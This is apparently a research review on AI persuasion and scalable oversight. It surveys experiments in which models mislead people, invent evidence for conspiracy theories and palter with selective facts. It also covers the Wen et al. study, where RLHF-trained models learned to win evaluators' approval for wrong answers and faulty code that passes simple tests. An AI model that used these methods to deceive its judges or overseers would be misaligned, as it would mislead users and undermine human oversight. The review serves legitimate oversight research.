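Students who weren't shown the correct answers responded no differently to a fifth argument after four false ones in a row. Students who saw the answers became warier, but the model still persuaded most of them after four wrong arguments. The fifth questions were the ones students felt least sure about, so the researchers ran a harder test in which the model tried to talk each of 420 students out of the correct answer they were most confident in. Among students who saw no answers, it succeeded in 38 per cent of cases when it had always been right before and 48 per cent when it had always been wrong, a difference that could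 easily be chance. Among those who saw the answers, the figures were 67 and 21 per cent.

Feedback therefore protects people against an adviser that is usually wrong, but makes them more vulnerable to one that is usually right until it has a reason to mislead. The students' trust also started high and fell only when they saw evidence of error, so a judge who never sees such evidence has little reason to become more careful. What people knew may explain the contrast with the quiz. Schoenegger's quiz takers knew most of the factual answers, whereas Jones and colleagues arranged for half of the confident answers in the first four conversations to be wrong, so confidence was useless for checking the model.

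Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested long exposure in ordinary life by giving 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot slipped in arguments against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. On a yes-or-no version of the question, this shifted about 1 per cent of people in the intended direction, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study shifted 21 per cent of another group, who had been using the ordinary version throughout. The covert campaign failed largely because the chatbot had too few chances to raise the subject, and 40 per cent of its targets never saw the policy mentioned. The result is therefore little evidence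 that people resist such arguments when they hear them, as a judge in an oversight procedure must.

Persuasion can also wear off after the conversation, but this doesn't help a judge who gives a verdict right after listening. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again.

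### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether truth has an advantage when people start out unsure. Across four experiments in the revised version, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 could take part. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a short text conversation, and participants rated their belief again.

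The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. Each version was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, so the ordinary safeguards made no noticeable difference.

The fourth experiment used newer models with the same permission to invent evidence. Three of them usually did as they were told:

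| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Truth advantage | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | −6.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | −2.4 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | +9.2 | 88.6% |

The truth advantage is measured in points of belief rather than the share of people persuaded, and it averages almost exactly zero across the three models. It also treats every theory as false, which is debatable for a few, such as the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. However, arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes in belief. They also had much more effect on what people said they would post on social media, perhaps because people are more careful about a claim when it could affect their reputation.

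The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly did not promote the theories it was told to promote. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and declined outright in 15.6 per cent, and belief fell by 14 points on average. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues got a weaker version of this result by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief shrank by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories worked as well as before. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model presented the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64 per cent of the standard model's.

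A model can mislead people without stating anything false by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is known as paltering. Checking each claim would miss this, so a procedure that relies on verified facts or quotations could still let people be misled. The results in the table are consistent with this, since Claude made the fewest false claims of the three models and raised belief the most, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

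Correction worked well. Participants who had heard the case for a theory read a warning that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first model's instructions and rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief typically ended up lower than it had been at the start. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and it didn't weaken the effect of that case. So correction didn't simply make people distrust whatever they had heard, as opposing experts sometimes do with jurors. GPT-4o could also undo the persuasive effect of newer models. But participants knew that the first AI had probably misled them, which gave GPT-4o an advantage that an opponent in a debate would lack.

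### What the judge has to go on

Whether truth has an advantage seems to depend on what the judge already knows. Jones and colleagues looked at the first conversation in each session, before the model had a track record, and at cases where it challenged an answer the student felt sure of. The model persuaded 84 per cent of students when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong, a truth advantage of 27 points. On the final questions of their first experiment, where students were mostly guessing, the figures were 76 and 82 per cent, so truth had no advantage. The quiz and conspiracy experiments fit this pattern, since people who knew most of the answers favoured the truth and people chosen for their uncertainty didn't. This is a problem for scalable oversight, which needs people to judge the questions they know least about. However, the comparison within Jones's experiments was exploratory,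 and the quiz and conspiracy experiments differ in many ways besides what people knew.

People's impressions of an AI advocate do little to help them tell whether it is arguing for a falsehood. Costello and colleagues report that participants found the AI more informative and more collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy theory, and came away trusting AI more. (One passage in the revised paper reports better ratings for the AI arguing against the theories, but the paper's abstract and discussion, like the first version, report the opposite.) Frequent AI users were harder to persuade, but the measure combines belief changes in both directions, so it doesn't separate discernment from stubbornness. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students with access to the answers could tell how often the model had been wrong, but not whether it was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead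 them.

Much of the model's persuasive effect comes from the argument itself. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a bare claim about which answer was correct, students abandoned their most confident correct answers 17 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in conversation. A judge who can't check the reasons may therefore be safer without them, but would then have only the adviser's record to go on.

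## AI against expert human persuaders

The human persuaders in the quiz experiments were members of the public who typed about 14 words per question, so Claude's lead over them is a poor guide to how an AI advocate would fare against a professional. Kobi Hackenburg of the UK government's AI Security Institute and seven co-authors have since tested AI models against people who persuade professionally or competitively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, released in June 2026 and revised that November, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

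### Debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, people from an online panel rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a human or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody told participants which. The models were instructed to persuade with facts and evidence. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference from that group.

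In the first two experiments, the AI models shifted attitudes by an average of 13.9 points. They beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters from world championships | 56 | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm | 19 | 5.9 points |

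The experts could earn cash bonuses of £1,000 and research the issues beforehand. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. Individual humans differed little from one another, and none did better than the AI average.

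Forty-three of the debaters returned for the second experiment after using a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Compared with the AI conversations in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. (The 4.6 points in the table come from a different version of the analysis.) Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, since the before and after figures come from separate experiments.

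The fourth experiment measured behaviour, using small amounts of real money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When 2,782 participants rated the same positions again five to ten months after the attitude experiments, about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained. About 5 per cent of the human persuaders' effect remained, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Even so, a shift in attitude that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

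### Length, speed and the number of claims

The average AI reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. The chat software widened this gap a little, because it stopped people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers made some of the AI models wait about as long as a debater before each reply and write about the same number of words, to see how much of the lead came from length and speed.

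The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the instruction every day. Let $E$ be the debaters' average message length, $p_t$ the share of the planned conversations completed by day $t$, and $M_t$ the model's average length so far. The next instruction asks for

$$\ell_t = \frac{E - p_t M_t}{1 - p_t}$$

words. With a target of 51 words, a model that had averaged 60 over the first 40 per cent of its conversations would get an instruction to write 45. The final average was 55.

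These limits made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive, which put it level with the coached debaters. They also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Consistent with this, participants' ratings of their partner fell most for how strong the arguments were and how much they felt they had learned, by nearly 12 points out of 100. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by roughly half as much.

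Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, the difference between human and AI persuaders was no longer statistically significant. Confident wording seemed to explain part of Claude's success in the quiz, but it explained none of the AI models' lead here, since they used fewer words like "absolutely" than the humans did.

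The experiment is good evidence that length and speed together produce the AI's lead, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason. The 89 per cent figure is based on averages over whole groups, which line up more neatly than individual conversations do, and nobody varied the number of claims while holding length and speed fixed. The experiment also doesn't show why more claims would persuade. Each may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point a particular listener cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would be the most worrying of the three explanations if they have to judge the arguments.

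The cap removed about two-thirds of the claims but only about 30 per cent of the persuasive effect, so a slow and brief AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. No one tested whether the cap made people's opinions more accurate. If a cap weakens true and false cases by the same proportion, it mainly keeps judges closer to their initial verdicts, which protects those who were right but leaves the others uncorrected. A cap may help more in a debate, because an opponent working at human length and speed makes about a dozen claims and so could not answer 37 one by one. Debate experimenters such as Carro and colleagues already limit the length of each argument.

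### False claims that people didn't notice

The most important finding for a judge is that participants' sense of being lied to had almost no relation to how inaccurate their partner's claims were. An automated system picked out the claims in each conversation and checked them by searching the web. Participants separately rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and these ratings was 0.05, which means inaccuracy accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in the ratings.

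Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with the feeling of having learned a lot as accurate claims were, and the two kinds persuaded about equally. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the total number of claims accounted for 89 per cent. If people had been discounting the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

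Some caution is warranted because mistakes in the automated checks would weaken the correlation, though they would have to be severe to hide a strong one. Nobody randomly assigned true and false claims to otherwise identical conversations. Participants also had little reason to look for errors because nothing depended on their being right, whereas a judge's job is to look for them. But a judge who wants to catch false claims still needs a way to recognize them, and the participants' impressions were almost no help.

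Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who is more optimistic and argues that if facts are what persuade people, this is good news for human reasonableness. That seems to describe the listeners fairly, since they responded to what looked like evidence, but it is less reassuring if they respond just as readily to evidence that is wrong.

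An advocate for a false answer can then invent as many facts as it needs without penalty, while an honest opponent has only true ones. The researchers conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the AI. The conspiracy experiments provide some support for this. Costello and colleagues weakened GPT-4o's case for false theories by about two-thirds by telling it to be accurate. Such an instruction can help even if the listener never notices it.

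### More facts, less accuracy

The idea that AI persuades through the quantity of information it provides comes from an earlier and larger project. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Each model received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or provide facts and evidence. Telling the models only to be as persuasive as possible shifted attitudes by 8.3 points. Telling them to use facts shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, more than any other instruction, while telling them to make moral appeals had a smaller effect than the basic instruction to persuade.

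On average, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. That rate probably falls as the number of claims grows. The cap in the later experiments removed 25 claims, which at 0.3 points each would have reduced the AI's persuasion by 7.5 points, but the actual reduction was 4.2.

Methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checks rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on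 text. In another test, a second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 drafts. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

The false claims may result from this search for material rather than cause the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

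Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive, either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models less so. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 persuaded 12.7 per cent of people with the instruction and 17.1 per cent with a simple request to persuade, after subtracting the change in a control group. Averaged over all four models in that experiment, the instruction made no clear difference. These results don't refute the link with claim density, because a model may produce plenty of facts without being told to, but they do suggest that other things matter too.

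### Tailoring the argument to the listener

An advocate who knows something about the judge could choose arguments to suit them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 900 people, each of whom argued an assigned side of a political or social question for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent without them 64.4 per cent of the time.

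That comparison combines the effects of the details and of using an AI. Isolating personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the details. The paper originally reported a significant difference (p = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error, which raised the p-value to 0.07. The estimated increase in the odds of agreement is 48.7 per cent, with a margin of error from a slight decrease to more than a doubling, so the experiment doesn't show whether the details helped.

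This result complicates the explanation based on length. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, yet it did at least as well as its opponents, who were ordinary people and wrote more.

Other evidence on personalisation is mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts defended their finding that tailoring political messages to demographic details made no difference, but agreed that better methods might succeed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations did better than generic ones in one of two experiments, and appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both.

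The 2025 British experiments are the best guide because they were much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation, including giving the model the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Hiding a judge's background and opinions from the advocates is therefore an easy precaution that would probably help only a little.

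### Labels and disclosed motives

Telling people that an AI wrote an argument has little effect on how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about a policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect or how accurate people thought the message was, even though nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

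Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, went further by telling some people what the AI was trying to do. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

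| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because at least 98 per cent of people in every group, including those who saw no notice, already knew they had been talking to an AI. The instructions did contain new information, and people who read them reported arguing back more in their own minds. Some of the effect may come from the order to conceal the goal, which makes any adviser look bad. Vaguer warnings may not be enough. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested AI shopping assistants that steered people towards sponsored products, and disclosures modelled on those of existing online shops appeared insufficient.

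In a debate or a consultancy, judges usually know that the advocate has been given a side to argue. They resemble the people who read the instructions, so the shifts of about 13 points in the other experiments may overstate how far an AI would move them. They may not judge better, though. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions on policies rather than accuracy, and a warning that makes people resist every argument will make them resist good ones too.

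### When the audience hears both sides

Nearly all these experiments measured people's attitudes towards a policy rather than their answers to a question with a known answer, so a large shift might have left people better or worse informed. Most participants also heard only one persuader, so they had to notice any false claims themselves.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that AI's success at persuasion in experiments hasn't shown up outside them. This is an important objection to forecasts about elections, where people can ignore or close a chatbot. It matters less for oversight, because a judge has agreed to listen, as participants in the experiments had.

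One experiment let the audience hear both sides. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. In each debate, two sides argued for and against a motion over six turns, and five people rated the debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from an even split given the number of ratings. It ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

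An opponent's replies may not explain the striking contrast with the one-sided conversations. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is weaker than most of the models that beat the champion debaters, and a formal debate leaves less room to win by speed. Raters also picked the more convincing side of a motion, which isn't necessarily the true one. The model's presentation was more polished but gave it no clear edge in the results. Raters scored it above its opponents for clarity, confidence and formality, and about level with them on evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

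## Checking one AI's answer when time is short

In most of the persuasion experiments, people had to judge an AI's claims from what they already knew. Someone supervising an AI at work could look things up, but only for as long as the job allows. When time is short, a judge may fail to finish reading the material, to check what the AI says about it, or to think of what could be wrong with the answer. Extra time would help a judge who hasn't finished reading, but it may do much less for one who is checking the wrong things.

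### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time than most experimenters do. They paid 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language very few people know. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and moved the slider again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without chatbots, and gave a last estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

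Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed by one word. The top suggestions were to look up the two words that differed.

Participants scored 73 per cent with the suggestions and 74 per cent without them. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

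Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same questions with no AI answer to start from, and they averaged 73 per cent. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and two scored only 50 and 58 per cent. Scores varied much less among people who had seen GPT-4's answer, as one would expect if most of them usually ended up agreeing with it. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but GPT-4 alone, web research alone and the two together all led to about the same scores. Someone who combined them well should have done better than either alone, unless the AI and the web searches went wrong on the same questions.

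Low effort doesn't seem to be the main reason. The last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer and had explicit permission to take more than 20 minutes. Few took longer, and those without the suggestions again scored 74 per cent.

### Why checking made people surer of wrong answers

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, on average, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports existing beliefs. A related problem is automation bias, in which people assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

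The participants' notes show how this happened. One, working on a question about hearsay, found several legal exceptions that seemed to fit GPT-4's answer and "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". Another found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. A third couldn't follow the law at all and sided with the AI because it is right more often than not, which is closer to automation bias.

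Much of what an AI says in support of a wrong answer can be true. In the Lojban example, GPT-4 began by explaining that the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". Both options began with those words, so confirming the translation would feel like a successful check but wouldn't help the reader choose between them.

Finding nothing wrong is only good evidence if the search would probably have exposed an error. Suppose that research exposes a share $d$ of the AI's wrong answers and never makes a right answer look wrong. When a search finds no problem, the judge's odds that the AI is right should become

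$$\text{odds after} = \frac{\text{odds before}}{1-d}$$

A judge who starts out 75 per cent confident that an AI's answer is right puts the odds at 3 to 1. If research exposes 40 per cent of errors, finding none should raise the odds to 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. If it exposes only 10 per cent, confidence should rise to just 77 per cent.

So even a careful judge will become surer of some wrong answers, but the judge's average confidence across all wrong answers should fall. If checking exposes 40 per cent of the errors, confidence drops to zero on those answers and rises to 83 per cent on the rest, for an average of 50 per cent. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they treated an unsuccessful search for errors as much stronger evidence than it was.

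Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 may have gone wrong on questions where the easiest pages to find are also misleading, which is hard to rule out with only 12 such questions. Participants also had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since their odds on GPT-4's answer grew by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong.

GPT-4's suggestions could have directed people to the weak points in its answers, but many of them were poor. Experts judged that only 39 per cent of the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55 per cent were. In the first group of 67 participants, people with the suggestions did slightly worse than people without them.

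### An early success and a simpler explanation

An earlier experiment had more hopeful results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and an Anthropic chat assistant that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from school subjects to professional qualifications. Others came from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

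| | People alone | Assistant alone | Assistant alone, best prompting method | People with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Questions about stories | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

People working with the assistant scored much higher than they did alone, and much higher than the assistant did. But these results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each task and excluded the top scorer, who in both cases did better alone than the assistant did. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which people supervising an AI in practice usually wouldn't.

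When Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts, they found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. The pattern was stronger when Bowman's group repeated the experiment with a better model. This fits a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and accepting the assistant's answer if you don't.

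A rough calculation shows how well that strategy could work. Someone who knows 43 per cent of the answers, and guesses among four options on the rest, scores about 57 per cent, as Bowman's participants did alone. Now suppose that this person accepts the assistant's answer to every question they can't answer, and that the assistant is right on 57 per cent of those:

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75$$

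This is almost exactly what people scored with the assistant. The match is partly luck, because the assistant was probably less accurate on the questions people found hard. Even so, participants could have scored about the same without evaluating any arguments.

The link between long conversations and wrong answers is weaker evidence than it looks, since people are likely to ask more about harder questions. But the strategy is a problem for relying on this result in scalable oversight, because it works only while people know things the assistant doesn't. Once the assistant knows everything they know, the strategy is no better than accepting every answer.

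For the questions about stories, by contrast, participants couldn't already know the answers, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its result. Some participants asked the assistant to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searched the story for it. This check takes seconds and doesn't require reading the whole story. It probably partly explains how participants did so well in five minutes, though people with no time limit score about 94 per cent on these questions.

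### Three minutes to read a story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used the same set of stories to study models that had learned to win people's approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is ordinary training on people's scores. During training, the scores normally come from a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings.

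The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about the stories and another to write computer programs. They then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after this training. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers about the stories, with three minutes per question and the story in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write tests for it.

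| Task | Time allowed | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, scores based on ratings of similar arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, scores based on general chatbot ratings | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more accurate, but people approved more of them. After the training in the top row, people misjudged 58.5 per cent of the answers they saw, which is worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

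Three minutes was far too little time to read a story. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics or with real passages taken out of context, and it contradicted itself less often than before training. An evaluator who searched for a quotation might well find it, but would need to know the rest of the story to see that it was misleading.

Evaluators did have time to read the programs, but not to check them properly. The trained model's programs were harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on tests. They typically wrote a few simple ones, and some faulty programs passed them all. During training, the model had been rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, so it had in effect been trained to pass the sort of tests that people write. Evaluators might not have caught many more faults by spending another ten minutes writing simple tests.

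Wen and colleagues presented their results as evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading without anyone intending it. Later work has weakened that claim considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The scoring model was never given the stories. Neither model had much chance of learning which answers were correct, so training could reward little besides sounding plausible.

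Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three training set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, and this time accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on people's approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the original experiment shows how strongly ordinary training produces this effect.

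The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how models normally turn out, but it is still evidence about how well people judge their answers. Whatever made the model persuasive, people with three minutes and access to the story approved about two-thirds of the model's wrong answers.

### Changing the time limit

None of these experiments compared different amounts of time, so we can't tell from them how many of the mistakes the time limit caused. Shaw and Nave (2026) made that comparison with 485 people in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They used short reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. A typical puzzle of this kind asks what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. The answer is second, but many people say first. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and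 others incorrectly. One group had 30 seconds per puzzle and the other had no limit.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Solved a puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

A 30-second limit made people worse at solving puzzles themselves. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about equally often with or without the limit. They followed correct advice less often under the limit, which may be partly because some ran out of time and Shaw and Nave counted a missing answer as wrong. The limit had no statistically significant effect on how well people distinguished correct advice from wrong advice.

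These puzzles need almost no reading and no outside facts, so the time limit mainly restricted thinking. People with unlimited time could have worked through the puzzle and noticed that the chatbot was wrong, yet three-quarters of those who consulted it accepted its wrong answer. Once they had a plausible answer, most of them seem not to have used the extra time to look for objections. The result can't be extended to long documents or technical claims, where a judge with 30 seconds couldn't check anything.

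A combination of money and feedback did help. In another experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some of them 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether they had been right. These people rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything. Shaw and Nave didn't test the money and the feedback separately, but feedback may well have mattered more. Recchia and colleagues offered much larger bonuses without feedback and saw little benefit, and Jones and colleagues found that students became warier of a misleading AI only when they saw the correct answers. Unfortunately, people supervising an AI on questions that nobody can yet answer don't have this feedback.

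Experts also change correct judgements on an AI's advice. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but in 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it did seem to make them worse, as the experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice.

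Time pressure may also change which bias causes errors. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another study of pathologists, found that the AI's advice influenced them more when it was close to their own first estimate, a sign of confirmation bias. Under time pressure, this link weakened, their confidence fell, and they relied more on the AI. The researchers suggest that automation bias takes over when people are rushed. If so, a hurried judge is less likely to defend a first opinion, whether it is right or wrong.

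One possible safeguard is to have people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people who saw the suggestion first worked faster but relied on it too much, whether or not they were under time pressure. But answering first may not help much when people know very little about the question. Recchia's freelancers recorded an estimate before reading GPT-4's answer, but their estimates were close to even odds on average, so the freelancers had no real opinion to defend.

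### Giving the judge an objection

If people rarely come up with objections themselves, someone else can supply them. Recchia and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment with 192 people, who each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They spent about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. Half of them first read two short arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

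The model was right on three of the four questions. People who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent overall and the others 69 per cent, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on how much people improved. They did make people more accurate where the model was wrong, which is encouraging, though Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison in advance. Reading both arguments also made people's stated confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right.

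Participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations about questions that GPT-3.5 had originally got wrong. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer when they asked. In another 40, participants noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the truth by questioning it in several ways. Catching contradictions won't work against an AI that tells a consistent false story, and Wen's trained model had already become more consistent when it argued for wrong answers.

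In a debate, the opponent supplies the objections, which should save the judge time. But the judge has to read two cases instead of one, and may need to check a misleading objection as well as a misleading answer. Neither debate researchers nor mock-jury researchers seem to have varied the judge's time directly to find out which matters more. Recchia and colleagues call for experiments on whether extra time improves or worsens people's checking when they start out believing the wrong answer.

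## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Since 2022, debate researchers have used QuALITY, the set of questions about stories used in Bowman's and Wen's experiments. The answer to each question is in the story, so the researchers know which side is right, but a judge doesn't have time to read enough to find the answer. The debate experiments keep only the correct option and a tempting wrong one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

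### Arguing with the story at hand

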